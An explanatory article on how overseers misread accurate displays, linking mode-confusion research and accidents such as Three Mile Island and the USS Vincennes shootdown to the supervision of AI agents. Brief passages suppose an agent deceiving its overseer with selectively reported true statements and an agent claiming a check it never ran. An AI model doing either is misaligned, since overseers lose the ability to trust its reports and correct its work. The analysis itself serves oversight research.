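# How Human Overseers Misread Accurate AI Outputs, and What Mode Confusion Research Predicts

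## What it means to misread an accurate display

A human overseer monitors an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong, but seldom sees the supervised process directly. A reactor operator watches lamps and gauges, a pilot watches cockpit screens, and someone supervising an AI model reads its messages and logs. To know what is going on, the overseer needs a display that matches the process and must also interpret that display correctly, and either condition can fail while the other holds.

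Suppose a hospital monitor correctly shows a heart rate of 72, but the sensor is on the patient in the next bed. The nurse concludes that the patient in front of her is stable. We can describe her error using the actual state (one patient has a heart rate of 72 and the other is unstable), the displayed statement (72, from that sensor) and the overseer's belief (this patient is stable). An overseer misreads an accurate output when the displayed statement is true of the actual state but the overseer forms a false belief based on it. False beliefs that the overseer already held or picked up elsewhere are not misreadings.

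A better sensor would not help this nurse, because the monitor measured the pulse correctly. This kind of failure is hard to study because the machine's log contains no error, so an investigator has to find out what the person believed.

### Four ways of misreading

People who supervise AI agents face the same problem. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database to carry out a task in many steps. Its overseer usually works from a trace, which records the agent's steps, reasoning text and evidence. Even when every entry is true, the overseer still has to decide what each one is about.

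An overseer can attach a true statement to the wrong object. For example, two agents are each handling a customer's refund when the notice "Refund of $240 issued" appears. The notice is correct for one customer, but the overseer closes the other customer's case. Engineers who build radar trackers use the term "data association" for deciding which object a measurement, label or report belongs to. Tracking software calculates the match, but a person at a screen has to make it by eye and memory, as the crew of the USS Vincennes had to before they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

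**Wrong mode** has the longest research history of the four. A mode is a system setting that determines what an input does or what a displayed number means. For example, an agent might have a rehearsal setting, in which it only simulates its commands, and a live setting, in which it carries them out. The trace shows "1,204 records deleted" in both settings. If the agent is live but the overseer thinks it is rehearsing, the overseer will mistake the line for a forecast when the records have already been deleted.

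Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, gave an early account of such errors, drawn from roughly 1,000 reported slips. Text editors then had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of restoring it. The person's intention and typing would have been right in text mode, but the person had mistaken which mode the system was in. Norman extended the point to displays. The meaning of a reading on an aircraft's autopilot or a digital watch depends on the mode, so someone who has the mode wrong will misinterpret a correct figure. The evidence is a collection of anecdotes, many of them with several plausible causes. It shows that these errors happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen.

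Mode confusion is the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, says it requires both a user who loses track of the setting and a device that treats the same input differently in different settings. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, which deals mainly with airliners, traces mode problems to misidentifying the mode, failing to understand how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what the system will do, so knowing the mode's name may not be enough. The usual result is an automation surprise, in which the system does something its user did not expect. Norman's text editors changed mode when their users told them to, but flight automation can also change mode by itself, in response to sensor readings or to protect the aircraft, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having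 touched anything. Later researchers have defined mode confusion formally, so that a computer can check a design for it. Norman's remedy, which *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises, was feedback that shows the user the system's state unambiguously.

**Wrong time** covers stale values and missed trends. Suppose an agent's status panel shows "no errors at 14:05". At 14:45, the overseer reads this and assumes the agent is still working, but it has been failing for half an hour. An overseer can also miss a trend when the display is current. For example, the panel correctly shows a computing bill of $80, and the overseer finds that acceptable without noticing that the bill has doubled three times since lunch.

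In cases of **wrong scope**, the overseer takes a true statement to cover more than it does. For example, an agent correctly reports that all 41 tests pass, and the overseer concludes that the program is correct. But the program fails on dates in other time zones, which none of the tests cover.

The four kinds of misreading can overlap. Mistaking a test database for the real one could count as wrong object or wrong mode, and the choice of label matters little. The labels are useful mainly because the different kinds of misreading need different fixes. For example, a name or number beside each message helps with wrong object but not with wrong scope.

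### Where the error sits in the overseer's mind

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, usually call an overseer's grasp of events situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* gives Endsley's list of errors for each level. The first level covers data that were not available, data that were hard to detect, failure to monitor, misperception and memory loss. The second covers missing or incorrect mental models (people's working ideas of how something functions) and over-reliance on default values. The third includes projecting a current trend too far.

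The nurse with the wrong patient's heart rate read the number correctly but failed at the second level, understanding, as did the overseer who took passing tests to mean that the program was correct. The overseer with the $80 bill failed at the third level. An overseer who once knew that the agent was running live, and forgot, would count as a first-level case of memory loss. Endsley's list sorts errors by the stage at which the person's picture of the situation went wrong, without separately recording whether the data were true. A tally of second-level errors can therefore mix people who misunderstood a correct reading with people who reasoned from a faulty one, so it can't be used to calculate how often people misread accurate outputs.

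### Neighbouring failures

Automation bias is accepting an automated system's output without enough checking, including when the output is wrong. Much of the writing on oversight focuses on this failure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a task, including risks that arise from the context of use. But two of the three forms of effective oversight it describes depend on catching the system's errors: detecting inadequate behaviour, and relying on the system when it works well while overriding it when it does not. An overseer who accepts an accurate report that "all 41 tests pass" and releases a faulty program has relied on a correct output, so a study that scored only acceptances and rejections would mark the decision as right. The third form, taking over when the system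 reaches its limits, comes closer to covering this case because the paper makes it depend on situation awareness.

Deception is harder to separate from misreading, because a system can deceive with true statements. An agent that has broken ten things and repaired one could report only the repair so that the overseer thinks the work is finished. This report may look exactly like an honest message that the overseer reads too generously, but a deceptive system selects or words its output because of the false belief it will cause. A clearer layout therefore helps overseers read an honest trace, but a deceptive agent can still use it to mislead them with selected true statements.

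Sometimes the overseer lacks a fact because no screen showed it. If a server has run out of disk space, the trace doesn't mention disks, and the overseer has never thought about them, the problem is missing information. This can be hard to separate from wrong scope, because whatever an overseer wrongly reads into "all tests pass" was also never displayed. The error is a misreading if a displayed statement led the overseer to the false belief. Real cases often involve both problems, as with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island.

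### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The electric power holding it open went off and a red lamp on the control panel went out, but the valve stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, while the operators believed it was shut. In the first 100 minutes, the cooling system lost some 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity, through the valve and a line the operators were using to drain the system.

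The lamp lit when the control system signaled the valve to open and went dark when that signal ended, whether or not the valve had closed. If a dark lamp meant only that there was no signal to open, it was accurate, and the operators misread it by concluding that the valve was closed. But the lamp was labeled "Light on - RC-RV2 open" (RC-RV2 was the valve). If the lamp is taken to show the valve's position, as the label suggests, then a dark lamp was a false indication while the valve was open, and the operators' mistake was to trust it. Accounts of the accident describe the lamp in both ways.

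The definition needs a rule for such cases, and the most workable one is to judge a display by what its signal could support. The circuit carried information only about the command, so the command was all the lamp could accurately show. The operators inferred the valve's position from the label and from their training, which had taught them that a dark lamp meant a closed valve. Under this rule, the case is a misreading of scope caused mainly by the design. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island incident summary* lists the missing valve-position indicator among the root causes and calls a command to close "not an adequate proxy". An American military design standard said that a change in a display should signify a change in what the equipment is doing, and not only that someone or something has operated a control. The plant had added the lamp only after the same valve stuck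 open a year earlier.

Another instrument in the room, the level gauge on the pressurizer, is a clearer example because its label doesn't complicate the question of whether it was accurate. The pressurizer is a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and the gauge correctly showed that its water level was high and rising. The operators took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water, so they cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Water was actually boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing the remaining water up into the tank. The reading was accurate for the pressurizer but was not a reliable guide to the water level in the core, which had no gauge of its own.

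The pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285°F. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the shift supervisor knew that the pipe normally ran hot because of a small leak, and thought it was still cooling after the valve had opened briefly, as it should. The supervisor therefore mistook an accurate sign that the valve was still open for heat left over from earlier.

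Later that morning the staff got a harder reading right. A radiation monitor high in the reactor building showed 8 rems an hour (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). The monitor sat behind lead that cut the radiation reaching it by a factor of 100. Taken at face value, this display was much more misleading than the lamp, but the people in the control room knew about the lead, so they multiplied by 100 and concluded that the level in the building was about 800 rems an hour.

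### Honest reports of bad work

The lamp raises the question of what a display is accurate about. This question comes up constantly with AI agents, because an agent both does the work and describes it. Suppose an agent writes: "I rewrote the date parser. 38 of 41 tests pass. I did not handle time zones." The report is accurate, but the parser is faulty. An overseer who reads the report and sends the parser back has read it correctly. One who remembers the 38, forgets the last sentence and approves the parser has misread an accurate output, though an onlooker might blame only the agent's coding.

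The quality of an agent's work and the truth of its report can vary separately. For instance, an agent may do sound work but claim a check that it never ran. So when an overseer approves something defective, it helps to establish what the report stated before asking whether the work was good. If the report was false, the agent's reporting needs repair. If it was true, training the agent to be more honest will not prevent the next mistake, but training it to put the time zones in the first sentence might.

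### More agents for each overseer

Gaube and colleagues name agents that act on their own across many steps among the systems that call for new forms of oversight. One reason is simple arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of an agent's outputs that are false, *a* the chance that the overseer accepts a false one, and *m* the chance that the overseer misreads a true one. The share of outputs that leave the overseer with a false belief is then

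*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *m*.

In an invented example, 10% of an agent's outputs are false, and the overseer accepts half of those and misreads 2% of the true ones. Accepted false outputs then make up 5% of all outputs and misread true ones 1.8%, so misreading causes about a quarter of the overseer's false beliefs. If the agent improves until only 1% of its outputs are false, accepted false outputs fall to 0.5% of the total and misread true ones rise to just under 2%, so misreading causes about four fifths of the false beliefs. The overseer has fewer false beliefs overall, but further gains in accuracy cannot prevent most of those that remain.

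The calculation holds *m* constant, which is optimistic when one person supervises many agents. An overseer of twenty agents could attribute each message to any of nineteen wrong ones, a mistake that is impossible with a single agent. Each agent may have different permissions and may be in either rehearsal or live mode, and a status line that was current when the overseer looked away may be out of date by the next visit. If each agent posts thirty messages an hour, the overseer has six seconds for each message.

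Nobody reads carefully at that pace, so developers turn to scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. One model may summarise another's trace, or search it for faults and pass the doubtful cases to a person. These methods reduce what the overseer has to read, but they also put another display between the overseer and the work. If a checking model examines forty steps of a four-hundred-step trace and reports "No problems found", the report can be true of those forty steps, but the overseer may take it to cover the whole trace.

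## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's radar and computer system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. The airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but several crew members reading the screens believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

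Aegis stored its data on tape, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes recorded the airliner's position, speed and height second by second, and most operators' button presses. But technicians could not extract data from the display system that the captain and two of his senior officers used, so nobody knows what those three called up on their consoles. The ship also did not tape its internal voice circuits, as Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, so any account of what the crew said to one another rests on memory.

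### Seven minutes and eight seconds

Bandar Abbas was a civilian and military airfield. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there eight days earlier, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17 local time, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

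The missile strike came 7 minutes and 8 seconds after first detection. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | Aegis record of Flight 655 | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian code 6760 | "Unknown assumed enemy", the label that standing orders required for any aircraft from Iran |
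| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, code 6760 only | A military code; "F-14" over the internal circuit |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An F-14, which the ship would engage at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge |
| 10:22 | 25 miles, 8,400 feet; then 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | One operator: 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then falling |
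| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | One operator: 7,800 feet, 450 knots |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Another operator: 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots (missile strike) | Two operators: 7,000 feet at 6 miles |

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the first missile left 17 seconds later.

The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, when the airliner was some 15 miles away. The crew's recorded radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 7,000 feet at 10:21, then 9,000 and 10,000 feet at 10:22, and each figure matched the Aegis data at the time. So within about two minutes of the firing, crew members were reading from their screens that the aircraft was climbing and announcing its altitude over the radio. The operator who remembered 7,800 feet and 450 knots at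 10:23 was handling one of the two warning frequencies. He also remembered seeing 10,500 feet a minute earlier.

Most of the reports that the aircraft was descending came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on air-defence information over the internal circuit. He testified that he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared that officers busy with the gunboats would forget the aircraft. He remembered reporting a falling altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9, although his own readout would have shown it rising. By the 9-mile report, Rogers had already given the order to fire.

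The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a readout in front of him, but he relayed the coordinator's reports without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude, and he relied on what this officer told him.

### A code from another aircraft

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 because of a transponder reading. A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic challenge with a code. Military aircraft can answer in a format called Mode II, but Airbus had never delivered a plane with Mode II equipment. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, and Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. At about 10:20 the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis never attached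 a Mode II code to this aircraft.

The investigators traced the reading to the way the supervisor's transponder display worked. It was separate from the main Aegis readout. To challenge an aircraft, the operator selected its symbol and set a range gate, the band of distances from which the equipment accepts replies. As the aircraft flew on, its symbol moved across the screen, but the gate stayed in place until the operator moved it by hand.

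The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate stayed near the airfield, about 47 miles from the ship. By 10:20 the airliner was 34 miles from the ship, so unless he had reset the gate, he was listening for replies from some 13 miles behind the plane. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the challenge. This was more likely because a layer of air over the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting.

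If this is what happened, the supervisor saw a real code from a military aircraft and attributed it to the airliner he had selected. This is a wrong-object misreading, and the equipment made it easy because the symbol and the gate could point to different places without the screen showing it.

Nobody ever identified the other aircraft. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, found the explanation plausible and noted that the signal appeared only once, early in the flight. The explanation does not account for the recollection of an air controller who remembered seeing code 1100 on his main readout. That readout showed only codes that Aegis had matched to a track, and the tapes contain no such match. He may have been remembering what he heard on the circuit.

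### One number for two aircraft

Aegis gave each contact a four-digit track number, and nearby ships shared these numbers over a radio data link. Operators used them to ask about an aircraft or to call up its details. The tapes show the following sequence:

1. At 10:17 the Vincennes gave the airliner the number 4474.
2. At 10:18 the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft over the link as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.
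3. At 10:21 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and transmitted the position of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the southeast. Its number was 4474.
4. At 10:22 one console on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The record for that number gave a distance of 110 miles, an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots.
5. Forty seconds later 4474 disappeared from the system.

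The U.S. Department of Defense report lists these events but draws no conclusion from them. Dotterway (1992) used them, along with interviews with Rogers, to develop an explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that Roberts supervised at the Naval Postgraduate School.

Rogers told Dotterway that when the contact reached 20 miles, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Neither he nor the operator who answered knew that Aegis had changed the contact's number, and the system gave no alert when it did. The operator typed 4474 into a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and so called up the friendly aircraft, a US Navy A-6 attack jet. The operator answered that the contact was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

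On this account, the display and the operator's answer were both accurate, since 4474 was the jet. Rogers formed a false belief because he was still using the number to mean the airliner. But the tapes confirm only that 4474 was reassigned to another aircraft and that one console briefly selected it. The question, the keypad entry, the descent and the figure of 459 knots all come from Rogers, who had an interest in an explanation that did not blame his crew. No data could be recovered from his own console or the two beside it, so nobody can check whether someone looked up 4474 there.

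The investigators found no moment at which two aircraft both carried the track number 4131, and concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred. That finding does not affect Dotterway's argument, which depends on two aircraft carrying 4474 one after the other.

### Explaining the reports of a descent

Fogarty's team could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes, so it asked two specialists from the Navy's medical service whether conditions on the ship had affected the crew's perception. Drawing on their advice, the team concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Under this explanation, which the team called "scenario fulfillment", the Mode II report convinced the coordinator that the contact was an F-14, and he then unconsciously altered what he saw to fit an attack.

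This would explain how a man whose display showed a rising altitude could report a falling one, and why the errors made the aircraft seem more threatening. Some evidence of strain doesn't depend on memory. The tapes show that the officer coordinating the ship's air defences pressed the wrong button five times while trying to authorise the missiles, and each time got the same message to select a weapon. But he was inexperienced in that post, which alone could account for the mistakes.

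Two operators remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385. The friendly jet's recorded speed was 448. This close match is the best evidence that the track numbers were mixed up, and neither expectation alone nor the stress account explains it.

The investigators also suggested a simpler error. Distance and altitude appeared on the same readout, and the coordinator may have read out the falling distance instead of the altitude, or announced only distances, which his listeners took for altitudes. Either mistake would make an approaching aircraft seem to be descending, but neither would explain the remembered altitude of 7,800 feet.

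The medical team itself may have doubted shared distortion. Roberts quotes a passage that Rogers, in his 1992 book *Storm Center*, attributes to the team's report. According to the passage, it was "highly implausible" that five or more operators, most of them experienced and all with time to study their displays, would distort the data in the same way. The passage warrants some caution because it comes through Rogers, but its reasoning is sound if the operators read their screens separately.

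Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, counted three people who supported the coordinator's account of a drop in altitude, and said it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. They probably had not. They were listening to the same circuit, and may have come to remember one person's mistake after hearing it repeated aloud. One operator who told the investigators that the altitude had dropped said that he had heard about it, and that his console had no altitude readout.

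This also weakens Dotterway's statistical argument. She collected 18 altitudes that crew members remembered, removed those that roughly agreed with Aegis and two others that seemed out of place, and plotted the remaining nine. These altitudes fell over time, with a correlation of −0.84, and the recorded altitude of the friendly jet fitted the trend. She concluded that eight operators had been seeing the jet's data.

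But removing the memories that matched a climbing aircraft was bound to make a climb harder to find. The downward trend also depends heavily on one man's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22. Without it, the correlation among the other eight points shrinks to about −0.46. One of those eight, plotted at 5,500 feet, comes from the operator who had no altitude readout.

The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Aegis had dropped the friendly jet's record by 10:23:45 at the latest, so nobody could have read the jet's altitude from it at launch or impact, when several of the low altitudes supposedly appeared. The tactical information coordinator, who did the most to spread the idea of a descent, also remembered the airliner's number changing to 4131 while the plane was still more than 30 miles away. He therefore seems to have known about the change that is meant to explain his error.

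Some of the low altitudes the crew remembered may have been readings from after the missiles struck. Four operators remembered 7,800 feet, at distances ranging from 15 miles down to 6, but an aircraft in a steady dive could not have stayed at one altitude all that time. After impact, the airliner fell through 8,300 feet at 10:25:14 and 6,500 feet ten seconds later. The investigators concluded that one of the four had seen the altitude about 33 seconds after impact and remembered it as the altitude at impact. The other three may have done the same, or picked up the figure from conversation. One crew member recalled hearing it after the shot, and the ship's report that evening gave 7,800 feet. This could explain many of the remembered altitudes, but not anything the coordinator said before the launch.

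A combination of these errors seems more likely than any single one. Someone may have read out the friendly jet's speed and altitude in answer to Rogers's question, the coordinator may have independently misread or misreported the airliner's altitude, and the crew may later have treated the sight of the falling wreck as part of the reported descent. The evidence does not establish how much each contributed. Crowe acknowledged that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports of a descent with the data, and called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake.

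Later accounts have treated the investigators' possible explanation as a finding, without new evidence from the ship. According to Roberts, five psychologists who had read the official report told a congressional committee in October 1988 that failures of judgement under stress had clearly contributed, and Congress later funded a research programme on decisions under stress.

The number mix-up later gained the same standing. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's historical office, states as fact that Rogers asked about 4474 and received an answer that was "true, but for the wrong aircraft". Cox lists the official investigation as one of two sources, but the investigation's timeline contains no such question or answer.

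### How USS Sides read the same aircraft

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and followed the airliner on its own radar. Its crew had heard the Vincennes identify the contact as an F-14, but they saw it climb to about 11,000 feet and read Mode III codes close to the correct one. Two of them judged it to be an Iranian civilian flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it.

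The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, decided the aircraft was no threat to his ship. He told the investigators he had considered how far away it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, and what had happened in earlier encounters. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Cox says Carlson also concluded that the first aircraft was an airliner, but kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

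The comparison shows that a crew who had heard the false identification could still read the climb correctly, but not which difference between the ships mattered. The Sides was not in a gun battle or directly in the aircraft's path, and its operators had not spent several minutes listening to the coordinator on the Vincennes. Carlson had the correct answer but did not share it. If Cox is right that he kept silent out of respect for a more advanced system, whose data in fact agreed with him, his silence was a separate failure of oversight.

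### Whether the altitude mattered

Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Fogarty's team said Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the outcome. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Climbing or not, an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still have attacked the ship. It was heading towards the Vincennes from an airfield that military aircraft used, and it had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe thought the mistaken Mode II code made little difference either, because the crew would still have treated the aircraft as possibly hostile without it.

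Crist gave the altitude more weight, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The order of events partly supports him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He fired after hearing that it was descending and speeding up. But in that same minute the aircraft also came close to the 10-mile range inside which his defences became less effective, so the order of events doesn't show which of the two led him to fire. The misreadings were real, but it is uncertain whether correcting them would have saved the aircraft.

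### Changes to the displays

Crowe found no fault with the data, but he recommended further work on how Aegis displayed them. He wanted the Navy to examine a way of marking a contact as "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also thought the most important information should appear there, separated from the rest, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays. Fogarty's team had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen.

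The investigators' list of what the operators' readout showed includes the selected aircraft's altitude, but not its rate or direction of climb. To tell whether an aircraft was rising, an operator had to compare its current altitude with one seen earlier, perhaps before a turn that threw books across the room. A marker showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would make that comparison unnecessary and would be hard to confuse with a distance.

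The marker's location also matters. If it had appeared only on the readout, an operator who typed 4474 would have seen the correct direction for the wrong aircraft. On the large screen, it could appear beside the symbol approaching the ship, so the captain could find it without a track number.

For the transponder problem, Fogarty's team recommended a setting that would make the range gate follow the selected aircraft automatically. Operators would no longer have to remember to move the gate, and the team believed that a failure to move it had produced the F-14 report. The team also asked the Navy to review how it trained operators to use the transponder display. It did not recommend that Aegis alert operators when a track number changed, or that the system wait before reusing an old number for another aircraft.

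## Other accidents in which the display was right

The Vincennes inquiry never settled why the crew misread a correct display. The four cases here involve a cruise ship, an airliner, a destroyer and a company's database. The false beliefs lasted from seconds to more than a day, and investigators were much surer of some explanations than of others.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. No one was injured. The officers thought they were in the Boston shipping lanes, 17 miles away. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

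The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable worked loose, and within another 20 minutes the satellite data had stopped for good. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. This method does not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship steadily west.

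The receiver gave a one-second burst of chirps when it switched to dead reckoning. From then on its small screen, in the chart room behind the main console, showed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, meaning that it had no satellite solution. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, using the coordinates on that screen. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

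The coordinates were accurate as dead-reckoning estimates, but the officers took them for satellite fixes, which is a wrong-mode misreading. The case fits only partly, because the officers spent most of their time at the console, where a map on the radar screen falsely showed the ship following its planned route. The receiver was sending a signal that marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot and the map display, had not programmed its equipment to check for that signal.

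The autopilot also had an alarm for bad position data. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched, both devices were calculating position from the same speed and heading, so their estimates matched and the alarm stayed silent. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set it off, and the officers had come to rely on it. They took its silence to mean that the position was right, when it showed only that the two estimates matched. This comes close to a wrong-scope misreading.

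The NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, which is roughly the time since departure. The time since the first loss of signal was about 33.5 hours.

A second navigation receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working, and the officers could have used it to find their error at any point near the coast. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the gap was at least 15 miles when the ship grounded, and if the drift was anything like steady, it had passed 10 miles by the time of those checks. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

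At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The echo was real, but he misidentified it, and because he already trusted the GPS position, he took the echo as confirmation that the position was right.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water ahead. He did nothing about either report. The depth alarm could have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero.

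The evidence for the equipment failure is strong. Investigators found the cable detached and reproduced the switch in tests. An automatic log on the bridge, which took its course and speed from the GPS, recorded the same few meaningless values from 13:11 on the first day until after the ship reached Boston. The NTSB is more tentative about why nobody noticed the letters. It suggests that the officers may have learned to ignore them after seeing them during many brief dropouts, and that they may have thought a second source was unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for years.

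### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) identifies the start of the final descent as the pivotal event. The crew began the descent in the right place, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

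Pilots of this aircraft could set a descent on the autopilot's control panel as either an angle or a vertical speed, and used a button to switch between the two. The digits 33 could stand for 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute in the other. The crew meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, which at an approach speed of, say, 140 knots is about 800 feet per minute. Entering 33 in vertical-speed mode would have produced the much faster descent that occurred. On this explanation, the panel correctly showed the selected rate and the crew read it as an angle, which makes the case a wrong-mode misreading.

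The commission wrote that it could not establish the reason for the high rate with any certainty. It considered it "quite probable" that either the crew misunderstood the mode or someone set the wrong value, perhaps by mechanically entering the number from the briefing. In the second case, the error began as a slip of the hand. The commission thought a fault in the panel "very improbable", but one version of that fault would have made the display wrong. Both pilots died, so nobody could ask them what they had believed.

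Four years later, in its report on the Royal Majesty, the NTSB called the crash a "good example of automation mode confusion" and wrote that the French investigation had determined that the pilots confused the two modes. The NTSB was reporting a possible explanation as a finding, as had also happened with the Vincennes.

*The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the German research group RVS, reports that the aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620. At 3,300 feet per minute, that gave the crew about 43 seconds, or slightly longer if the descent built up gradually.

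In those seconds the aircraft was descending four times too fast, with its nose unusually low and its speed rising. The Commission of Investigation thought these signs were obvious enough to have alerted the crew. Its reasons why they did not included poor communication between the pilots, skipped call-outs and height checks, and a late change of approach that left both men concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. If the pilots misread anything, it was therefore only the control panel, and they did not correct the mistake because neither was monitoring the descent.

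### USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. The destroyer's helmsman had just reported that he could not steer. Steering control had moved to the station next to his, but according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, steering "was never physically lost".

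Crew members could steer the ship from several stations, so the relevant mode was which station had control. At 05:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and work the throttles at once, so he ordered the throttles moved to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman. The crew unknowingly transferred the steering as well. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect, and the rudder returned to the centre. He had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to swing left.

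The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which tightened the turn towards the tanker. The NTSB, which also investigated, found that nobody on the bridge was monitoring how this sailor carried out his orders.

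The accidental transfer was possible because the captain had put the steering into a backup manual mode at 04:36. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that in this mode any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

In the Singaporean timeline, the helmsman reported the loss of steering at about 05:21, a station at the stern had control by about 05:23, and the ships collided just before 05:24. The Navy says the crew took about three minutes to regain control. Meanwhile, the crew announced over the loudspeakers that steering was lost and switched on the two red lights that signal a vessel cannot manoeuvre, which spread the false belief beyond the bridge.

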